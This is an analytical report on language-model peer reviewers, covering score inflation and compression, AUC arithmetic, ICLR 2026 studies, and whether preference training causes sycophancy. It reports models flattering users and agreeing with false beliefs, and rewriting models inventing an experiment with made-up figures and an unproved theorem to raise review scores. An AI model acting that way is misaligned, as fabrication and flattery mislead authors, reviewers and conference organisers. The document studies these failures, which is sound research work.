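Suppose three in ten papers submitted to a conference are strong, and the conference accepts those that score 5.5 or more. Human reviewers give weak papers an average of 4 and strong papers an average of 6, with a spread of 1.5. An inflated reviewer scores every paper three points higher than the humans do. A compressed reviewer gives weak papers an average of 6.9 and strong papers an average of 7.1, with a spread of 0.5.

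| Reviewer | AUC | Weak papers accepted | Strong papers accepted | Chance that an accepted paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.83 | 16% | 63% | 63% |
| Inflated | 0.83 | 84% | 99% | 34% |
| Compressed | 0.61 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 30% |

The last column follows from the others. In a batch of 1,000 papers, human reviewers accept 189 of the 300 strong ones and 111 of the 700 weak ones, so 63% of the 300 papers they accept are strong. A paper's chance of being strong rises only from 30% to 34% if the inflated reviewer accepts it, and hardly at all if the compressed reviewer does.

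The inflated reviewer is easy to correct. Moving the threshold from 5.5 to 8.5 restores the human results exactly.

The compressed reviewer's acceptance rates for weak and strong papers differ most at a threshold of 7.0. At that threshold, the conference accepts 42% of weak papers and 58% of strong ones, so 37% of accepted papers are strong. If it raises the threshold to about 7.2 to accept 300 papers, as the human reviewers did, 120 of them are strong. Random selection would have picked 90. The compressed reviewer therefore keeps about 30% of the human reviewers' advantage over chance.

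The compressed reviewer's AUC is low because the gap between weak and strong papers shrank to a tenth of the human gap, from 2 points to 0.2, while the spread shrank only to a third. The high average does not affect the AUC, which would still be 0.61 if the same reviewer averaged 4.9 for weak papers and 5.1 for strong ones. With those lower averages and the original threshold of 5.5, the reviewer would accept only 14% of submissions and look strict, but 56% of the accepted papers would be weak.

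An acceptance rate, such as the 98% or more in Verma and Landrum's study, can't show whether a higher threshold would correct a lenient model. A small average difference from human scores can't show this either. *Paper Circle* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B rate 50 papers from ICLR 2024. On several of the scores, the average errors were moderate, but the correlations with human scores were generally below 0.25.

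How real models compare with the compressed reviewer depends on their noise as well as their slope. Judging by the averages Sharma and colleagues reported, GPT-4o's ratings of ICLR 2025 papers rose about a third as steeply with quality as human ratings did. In the example, a slope that flat would lower the AUC from 0.83 to 0.62 if the spread stayed at 1.5. GPT-4o's spread may well be smaller, which would make its AUC higher.

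### Ties and the ends of the scale

The example lets reviewers give any score, but real forms allow only a few. If each reviewer has to round to ICLR 2026's even grades, the human AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.79 and the compressed reviewer's from 0.61 to 0.58. If discriminating power is measured from the chance level of 0.5, the human reviewers lose about a tenth of it and the compressed reviewer loses almost three-tenths.

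Rounding also leaves the conference few acceptance thresholds to choose from. Nearly all the compressed reviewer's ratings become a 6 or an 8, so the conference can accept almost all the papers, only the 47% with an 8, or almost none. To accept 30%, it would need another way to choose among the papers with an 8.

When a reviewer gives nearly every paper the same rating, ties alone can severely limit how well its ratings separate strong papers from weak ones. With the shorter of the two prompts in *PRAIB*, DeepSeek-V3 gave an 8 to 93.1% of papers. If three in ten papers were strong, its AUC could not exceed 0.62, even if every paper that got a different rating were strong and rated higher than 8.

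Inflation can also create ties by pushing scores to the top of the scale. In the example, raising every score by three would put a quarter of strong papers above 10, but only 2% of weak ones. If the form caps scores at 10, the AUC between strong and weak papers barely changes, but the conference can no longer tell which of the strong papers are best.

Telling excellent papers from good ones is a harder test than telling acceptable papers from unacceptable ones. In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, all three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters. The published test statistics don't fit the stated sample sizes, so they can't safely be converted into AUCs.

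### Predicting decisions at ICLR 2026

Baumann and colleagues used Pangram's labels to identify AI-generated reviews from ICLR 2026. They averaged each paper's human and AI-generated ratings separately, then used AUC to measure how well each average predicted the conference's decision.

| Papers included | Number of papers | AUC, human ratings | AUC, AI-generated ratings | AUC, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
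| At least one review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two reviews of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

On the 8,015 papers, the AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 for human ratings and 0.8 for AI-generated ones. Baumann and colleagues treat the difference as a practical drawback of relying on models whose judgments are similar.

Human and generated scores both influence the decisions they are being tested against, since area chairs see both. A paper tends to have more human reviews than generated ones, so the human average is less noisy and makes up more of what the area chair sees.

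Reviewers' ratings can predict decisions well even when they reflect no knowledge of the papers, because a high rating helps to push a paper over the acceptance threshold. If four reviewers at a conference rated every paper at random without reading it, and the organisers accepted the 39% of papers with the highest averages (ICLR 2026's rate among papers that reached a decision), one reviewer's ratings would predict the decisions with an AUC of 0.73. The average of the other three reviewers' ratings would have an AUC of 0.92.

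The gap between 0.822 and 0.710 could therefore arise without any difference in judgement. The same circularity explains why the average of all ratings predicted decisions best, so this result isn't evidence that generated reviews improved the decisions.

The papers with at least two reviews of each kind give a fairer comparison. ICLR 2026 papers had 3.9 reviews on average, so most of these papers probably had two of each. With two random ratings on each side, both AUCs in the imaginary conference would be 0.84. The real ones were 0.798 and 0.751, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. This gap is less than half the original one, but the number of reviews doesn't explain what remains.

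The remaining gap may mean that generated ratings contain less information about the paper. Area chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. According to Kim and colleagues, the form area chairs used to grade reviews at ICML 2026 put a review "that appears to be fully LLM-generated" in the lowest of seven grades, alongside generic and dismissive reviews. If ICLR's area chairs held a similar view, their decisions would follow generated ratings less closely even if those ratings were just as good. Compression would have a similar effect, because ratings that barely vary do little to change a paper's average.

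A rating that played no part in the decision avoids some of this. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared single reviews with the average of a paper's other reviews and found a correlation of about 0.50 for human reviewers at ICLR and 0.48 at NeurIPS. Sakana AI's automated reviewer correlated at only 0.145 with the average human score on ICLR 2024 papers. The human figures have an advantage, since the public ratings from 2024 are the ones reviewers settled on after discussion. Among the pre-discussion ratings from ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between two human reviewers of the same paper. At that level of agreement, one human rating would correlate at about 0.27 with the average of three others.

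### Panels made up of models

If a single model's rating contains little information, a conference can learn more by averaging ratings from several models only to the extent that their errors differ.

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each review the same 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers on a scale from 1 to 10. Despite a prompt to keep "incredibly high standards", GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. The models' scores correlated at 0.15 with individual human scores and at 0.49 with each other. Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.14 in this sample.

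A model therefore predicted a human reviewer's rating about as well as another human did. The difference shows up only when scores are averaged. If each of *m* reviewers correlates at *c* with an outside rating and at *r* with one another, their average correlates with the outside rating at

*c*√*m* / √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The table applies this formula to the correlations from the 60 papers, with one further human reviewer's rating as the outside rating.

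| Reviewers averaged | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Three human reviewers would reach 0.21, the most that any number of models could reach. By the same arithmetic, adding one model to a panel of three humans would help about as much as adding a fourth human, if the model's scores were first put on the same scale. A second and third model would add less, and repeated runs of one model would probably add less still, because they presumably agree even more closely than GPT-5.1 and Claude do.

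These figures are rough because they come from only 60 papers. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the models runs from about 0.27 to 0.66. The estimated correlation is in line with the average of 0.48 among the three reviewers at Agents4Science.

The models may agree with one another more than human reviewers do because they measure a paper's quality more accurately. If models and humans were all giving noisy readings of the same quality, the correlation between a model and a human would be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26, but Claude reached only 0.12. This may be because the models also agree about something that human reviewers don't reward, though the sample is too small to be sure.

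### Higher scores without new science

Writing style is one candidate for what the models share. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the same 60 papers without running any new experiments. They gave the rewriting model each paper's source text and generated review, and told it to fix the weaknesses and aim for a 10. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the new versions.

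Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 1-to-10 scale across four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewers. One rewrite cost about 25 cents. On average, the edits added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust", than they removed.

Baumann and colleagues read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that some of the changes went beyond style. One paper had gained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a new theorem without a proof. The average gain therefore reflects both a preference for certain wording and a failure to recognise fabricated content. Some of it may also have been deserved because the writing was clearer, but none of these changes would improve the underlying research.

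Rewriting has little effect on discriminating power if everyone does it, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm comes from unequal use and is greatest when scores are compressed. In the worked example, suppose rewriting adds 0.45 points to each weak paper's score and no strong papers are rewritten. The human reviewers' AUC would fall from 0.83 to 0.77 if rewriting raised their scores by the same amount. The compressed reviewer's AUC would fall from 0.61 to 0.36, so a rewritten weak paper would usually outscore a strong one. If half the authors in each group rewrote their papers, the compressed reviewer's AUC would fall only to 0.60.

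*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar effect of authorship. Language-model reviewers gave model-written papers an average score of 6.21 and human-written papers 5.94, and the acceptance rates were 78% and 49%. A small difference in scores can go with a large difference in decisions when many scores are close to the threshold. The model-written papers may have been better in some respects, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

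### Student programs with known answers

Peer review has no answer key, so every AUC for papers depends on some human opinion of them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied a task where experts could establish the right answers. They had language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had fourteen models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and found about 7.5% of it invalid because it gave a wrong suggestion or referred to code that didn't exist.

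Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. High overall accuracy can hide this because so little of the feedback was invalid. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid, a judge that recognises 96% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones is still about 91% accurate overall.

| | Judged valid | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback | 888 | 37 |
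| Invalid feedback | 56 | 19 |

This judge is right 91% of the time, while a program that called every piece of feedback valid would be right 92.5% of the time. The judge's approval raises the chance that a piece of feedback is valid only from 92.5% to 94%, and two out of three of its rejections are wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, fewer than any other. The d′ model suggests that its threshold was different and its discriminating power was not. If a judge approves feedback whose score passes a threshold, then

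d′ = *z*(share of valid feedback approved) − *z*(share of invalid feedback approved),

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which approved 83.8% and 46.5%, d′ comes to 1.07. For a judge that approved 96% and 75%, it comes to 1.08. Both imply an AUC of about 0.78. The comparison is approximate, because it assumes normal distributions with equal spreads and treats the limits of 96% and 25% as exact values. On that reading, most of these judges had moderate discriminating power and a threshold so low that it went largely unused.

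Combining the 14 judges helped less than one might expect. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a rule that rejected feedback if at least four judges called it invalid. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. By the same formula, the rule's d′ is 1.20, only slightly better than a single judge's.

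The judges often missed the same invalid feedback. If each had missed 80% of it independently, all 14 would have missed any given piece about 4% of the time. Instead, all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid pieces (29% in one of the study's figure captions), and no vote among them could have caught those errors.

Jain and colleagues also developed a statistical correction for the judges' leniency. Let *g* be the true share of valid feedback from a model, *p* the share of valid feedback that a judge recognises, and *n* the share of invalid feedback that it recognises. The judge will approve a share

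*A* = *g* × *p* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *n*).

The first term is valid feedback correctly approved, and the second is invalid feedback approved by mistake. If human labels reveal *p* and *n*, the equation gives

*g* = (*A* − (1 − *n*)) / (*p* + *n* − 1).

The judge in the table approved 94.4% of the feedback, and the formula recovers the true rate of 92.5% from this. But the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in *A* becomes an error of nearly five points in *g*. The less a judge discriminates between valid and invalid feedback, the closer the denominator is to zero, and if the judge approves both equally often, the correction is impossible.

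To reduce this error, Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 feedback-writing models at once. With human labels for five of the models, their estimate of the share of valid feedback from a sixth model was off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the best voting rule. Without human labels, the error reached 15.8 points, so the correction depends on people checking a good deal of feedback by hand. It also assumes that a judge's *p* and *n* are the same whichever model wrote the feedback.

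Even a perfect estimate of *g* does not change individual verdicts. In the table, the correction shows that about 56 of the 944 approved pieces are invalid, but it cannot identify them because every approved piece has the same verdict. A conference with a similar set of checked papers could use the method to estimate how many of its submissions deserve acceptance, but it would need another way to determine which ones.

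## Whether preference training makes reviewers lenient

Emi, Akella and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all suspected that language models overrate papers because they have learned to please people, but none of them tested the idea. This explanation requires four things to be true. People who compare a model's answers must prefer the agreeable ones. The developer's training must pick up that preference. The training must then make agreeable answers more common. Finally, the model must go from agreeing with the user to also praising a paper that somebody else wrote.

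### How a preference becomes a habit

Developers who use RLHF start by fitting a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number *r*. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that when a person compares two answers,

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If the first reward is higher by 1, the first answer wins 73% of the time. The developers choose the rewards that best fit the choices people made.

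They then train the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If the starting model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(y), the best compromise between reward and penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the reward change the model a lot. DPO aims at the same solution.

Suppose a model either praises or criticises each paper, and all praise earns one reward and all criticism another. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of praise by exp(reward gap/β). A gap of 1 means that raters prefer praise 73% of the time. If β is 0.5, training then multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so a model that praised half of all papers before training would praise 88% of them afterwards. A gap of 0.2, which means that raters prefer praise only 55% of the time, has the same effect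 if β is 0.1.

The effect also depends on how often the model would have praised the paper before this training. If it would have done so only 1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises this to just 7%. The increase is much larger if the model could have gone either way.

The same formula predicts what happens to ratings. Suppose that the model's ratings of a given paper follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, and that each extra point adds *c* to the reward. After training, the ratings still have variance *v*, but their mean is

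*m* + *cv*/β.

If *v* is 1 and *c* and β are both 0.5, every paper gains one point. In the simple model of a score, *a* rises while *b* and the noise stay the same, so AUC doesn't change. A simple preference for praise would explain score inflation but not score compression, unless many ratings reached the top of the scale or the language model's ratings were more uncertain for weak papers than for strong ones.

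Verdicts, by contrast, become less informative. If a model accepts 20% of weak papers and 80% of strong ones before training, multiplying the odds of acceptance by 7.4 raises those rates to 65% and 97%, and the AUC of the verdicts falls from 0.80 to 0.66. The model's underlying probabilities still separate the papers as well as before, but an "accept" alone no longer tells the reader much about which papers are strong.

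### When training makes agreement more common

Nothing in these formulas gives agreement the higher reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. They proved that, for a given prompt, this happens exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers.

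Both averages are taken over the answers that the starting model would give. When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If they do, agreement becomes more common.

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward favours agreement when the log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are positive. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten correcting answers 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that agreement beats it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are then

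0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09,

so light training would make the model correct people more often. Heavier training can reverse the direction again, because the exponentials give extra weight to the answers with the highest rewards, and a few spectacularly rewarded flattering answers could dominate.

To see which case is typical, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Correction therefore usually scored higher, but in a large minority of cases training would encourage the model to agree with the user's mistake.

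They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a model that had not yet had preference training, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The model also agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after RLHF than before it.

The proof assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. But it applies to any behaviour, not only agreement. Researchers could use a reward model to compare lenient and harsh reviews of the same weak papers and see which kind scores higher. No published study of language-model reviewers appears to have made this comparison.

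### What raters reward

Some of the earliest evidence that preference training makes models more positive comes from a test unrelated to reviewing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic's models to complete sentences about people of various races and religions. A separate program scored how favourable the completions were, and those from the RLHF models were "much more positive" than those from plain language models.

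These models had not gone through the usual stage of training on example answers, so that stage can't explain the change. But Bai and colleagues had also collected examples of harmful text to train against, and learning not to insult religious groups doesn't necessarily make a model lenient toward bad manuscripts. The scoring program was flawed too, and gave a score near zero to a neutral sentence that described an atheist as "critical of religious dogma".

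Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to reviewing in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated the request with an added remark, for example that the user had written the text, really liked it or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it.

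Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether people's choices could have taught assistants to agree with users. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. No single feature changed the probability that people would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but people also favored truthful answers.

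The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, although for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. If the same pattern holds for reviews, training might penalise curt criticism but not criticism that comes with reasons.

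Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tracked Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. The model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion, but it already did so to some extent at the start, so earlier training had probably contributed. When the researchers used the same reward model only to select the best of several answers, two other forms of sycophancy declined.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), measured people's preference for agreement in three datasets. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The last three columns apply the formulas above to the pairs in which one answer was more agreeable, for a model that starts at even odds.

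| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Implied reward gap | Agreeable answers after training, β = 0.5 | Agreeable answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 | 67% | 97% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 | 67% | 97% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 | 55% | 73% |

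The calculation probably exaggerates the effect. It attributes the whole advantage to agreement, although the more agreeable answer may also have been more accurate, and it assumes an ideal solution that real training doesn't reach. Still, it shows that strong optimisation can turn a weak preference into a consistent tendency, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues' description of the preference as weak is only partly reassuring.

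Some of the preference for validation was also justified, because people in all three datasets tended to favour it when the user's factual claim was correct. Results differed across the datasets for claims that needed correction. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

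Claims about the user's own actions and outputs are the category closest to feedback on a manuscript. When these claims were unverifiable, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Chatbot Arena, but a disadvantage of 1.5 in Community Alignment. A developer's choice of preference data could therefore determine whether training encourages kindness about people's work.

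Developers also use language models to grade answers during training, and the values those graders apply may lead them to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would make a grader favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with instructions that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked the values most likely to increase sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

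Developers can also use preference training to favor criticism. *PaperCritic* (2026) trained a reviewing model by DPO on 5,238 pairs of reviews of 873 papers. The reviews in each pair had the same length, and the preferred one contained more sound or more substantive criticisms. If preference training makes reviewers lenient, the cause is what people preferred rather than the method itself.

### Flattering a user and praising someone else's paper

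All of this concerns agreement with the person asking, who in peer review is usually a reviewer or organiser with no reason to want the paper praised. A model that simply deferred to that person would be strict when asked to be. But GPT-5.1 rated ICLR 2026 papers far above the human average even when Baumann and colleagues told it to keep very high standards, so simple deference doesn't explain its ratings well.

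Authors presumably often paste in their own drafts and ask for a review in much the same words a conference reviewer would use, so the model perhaps can't distinguish the two. If training made the model's responses to authors kinder, that kindness might extend to every request that contains a paper. Papers are also written in the first person ("we show that ..."), so their claims appear in much the same form as a user's opinions.

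Experiments suggest that models give special weight to a user's own opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with mistaken beliefs more often when the user stated them in the first person than when the prompt attributed them to someone else, such as a professor of computer science. The level of expertise the user claimed made almost no difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reports that the perspective of the input, its form and its stated certainty all affect sycophancy. The underlying study, *Ask don't tell* (2026), set out to separate these influences, which vary together in ordinary conversations.

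These results make it less likely that models flatter third parties as much as they flatter users. But the results concern beliefs about a question, whereas a reviewer judges a piece of work.

Syco-bench, a public benchmark, has a test that is closer to reviewing. It measures how much more a model favours an idea credited to the user than the same idea credited to someone else. Models' scores differ substantially and are only weakly related to their scores on the benchmark's other three tests, which cover siding with the user in an argument, mirroring the user's position and playing along with delusions. Sycophancy may therefore be several separate behaviours, and a model that gives in to pushback isn't necessarily lenient with manuscripts.

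The stated author of a text can affect a language model's judgement even if the user has no connection to the text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between literary texts under different author labels. They picked the AI-written text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% when it was correctly labelled as AI-written, and 65.7% when it was wrongly labelled as human-written. This shows that a model can favour a text for reasons other than its content or a wish to please the user. It can't show whether labelling a text as human-written raises scores overall, because the models chose between texts instead of rating them.

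Researchers could test for sycophancy by giving a model the same paper with different prompts, saying that the user wrote it, that a colleague of the user wrote it, that a stranger wrote it, or that the user is a reviewer who has to recommend acceptance or rejection. If the rating is high only when the user is the author, the cause is sycophancy in the ordinary sense. If it is high every time, the model is generous to papers in general, and that generosity needs another explanation. No published experiment appears to have done this with research papers and conference ratings.

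### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Comparing a model before and after preference training helps show whether the training makes it lenient. Commercial developers rarely release the earlier versions, but some open projects publish a copy, or *checkpoint*, from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

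A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate example answers to requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training comes next. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics.

Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks that capture different kinds of sycophancy:

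- **SycEval** asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then pushes back with increasingly elaborate objections. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- **The Perez benchmark** describes a user with certain opinions on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to take a side. The score is how often it takes the user's, so 50% is neutral.
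- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice and combines several measures, including how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The table gives their scores in per cent. A higher score means more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
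| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

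Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, but the largest was 7.2 points, for Tülu 3 on the Perez benchmark. In the other cases the score fell or stayed the same, so the average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. Every model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

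The 92% figure understates how much the later stages sometimes contributed. It includes sycophancy that the base model already had and, on the Perez benchmark, the 50% that a neutral model would score. Tülu 3's score on that benchmark rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points (36%) came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on the same benchmark, came from RLVR, so later training other than preference training can also increase sycophancy.

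SFT had a mixed effect as well. It added 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT, but all three models were less likely to give up a correct answer on SycEval after SFT than before it. The base models' scores are less certain, because many of their answers were malformed and Yang and colleagues had to filter out the incoherent ones.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity when its answers agreed with a user and when they didn't, and used this as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic. Adding it barely affected OLMo 3, though subtracting it made OLMo 3 less sycophantic. They could then measure how strongly each training example activated the direction.

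SFT examples and preference examples activated the sycophancy direction to a similar degree in SmolLM3. SFT examples activated it more strongly in Tülu 3, and preference examples did in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and in every model the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy in total than preference training does.

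That comparison may be unfair to SFT, because a model learns to imitate examples in SFT but learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers in preference training. The average amount of flattery in the preference data therefore matters less than whether the preferred answers contain more of it than the rejected ones. They did for all three models, which is the direction the preference hypothesis predicts, although the resulting change in behaviour was small.

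Preference training may also have affected the smaller models indirectly, because much of their SFT data came from larger models that had been through it. If the larger models had learned to flatter people, the smaller ones would have learned it by imitation, and Yang and colleagues would have measured it as an effect of SFT. They acknowledge this possibility, and also that three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters may not represent larger ones.

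Their results are nevertheless the best evidence against treating preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. They are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' proof, which allows the effect to go either way. They are also consistent with the increase during Claude 2's training, since different preference data can produce different results. But none of the three benchmarks contains a paper, a rating or a recommendation to reject. Results on SycEval and the Perez benchmark moved in opposite directions during SFT, so we can't safely infer from these benchmarks what happened to review scores.

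### Other reasons for lenient ratings

SFT could make reviewers lenient by teaching them to imitate courteous text. Scores on ELEPHANT's validation measures rose sharply during SFT, and the datasets that scored highest on the sycophancy direction tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad". A model that has learned to answer every request warmly may also write warm reviews. The effect depends on the text the model imitates. OpenReviewer and the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on real conference reviews were not lenient on average.

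A model may also overestimate the quality of the average submission. Its training data contains many published papers and far fewer rejected ones, so it might treat a submission as likely to be published. A poorly informed reviewer keeps every rating close to the average it expects, so the model's ratings would be high and vary little, like GPT-4o's at ICLR 2025, even if it had no tendency to please.

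GPT-4o's strictness as an area chair also fits this explanation, because human reviews gave it evidence it otherwise lacked. Akella and colleagues found smaller errors after telling models where most scores should fall, which fits too, although a clearer scale could also have reduced the errors.

The wording of the prompt affects how lenient a model's reviews are. GPT-5 was strict in some studies and generous in others, but the studies used different papers and different prompts. A model's training can't explain why it treats the same paper differently under two prompts. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model overrated weak papers, came closer to human reviewers on strong ones, and was highly sensitive to its instructions.

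This is compatible with the finding in *Style over Substance?* (2026) that language-model reviewers are largely insensitive to variations in the prompt. The study compared scores for versions of the same papers rewritten in different styles, and the direction and significance of the differences stayed the same under other prompts. A prompt that added two points to every version would not have changed those results. Prompts can therefore change how leniently a model scores papers overall without changing which features of a paper raise its score.

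Some of those features concern wording. In *LLM-REVal*, model-written papers won 66% of the comparisons with human-written ones and lost 26%, perhaps at least partly because the reviewing models favoured their style. A bias toward fluent, confident prose would raise the ratings of weak but well-written papers. Preference training could strengthen this bias, but a model could also acquire it from the edited text it learned to predict.

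Reinforcement learning could also compress ratings without rewarding praise. Bai and colleagues note that it typically gives a model a much narrower range of outputs. Suppose a model gives a weak paper a 6 with probability 0.4 and an 8 with probability 0.6, and a strong paper the same ratings with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Their average ratings are 7.2 and 7.6. If training makes the model always choose its most likely rating, both papers get an 8 and the difference disappears. This would lower the slope and AUC, whereas raising every rating by the same amount would not.

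Verma and Landrum attribute leniency to the models' values. They gave six OpenAI models the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure what people consider important. All six scored higher on self-transcendence (concern for others) and openness to change than on conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Verma and Landrum argue that these priorities don't suit peer review, which relies on upholding standards.

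The six models had similar values, but o3 and GPT-5 rejected about a third of the manuscripts while the other four rejected almost none. Their shared profile can't explain that difference. It might still make leniency more likely, but checking this would require models with different profiles. A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor predictor of how it reviews.

Preference training alone doesn't determine how strict a language-model reviewer is. As far as is publicly known, all the leading commercial assistants go through some form of it, yet at Agents4Science GPT-5 was harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro generous towards the same papers. Preference training could still have made both models more generous than they would otherwise have been. Comparing the finished models can't rule that out, because nobody knows how they would have rated the papers without that training.

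### An experiment that would settle the question

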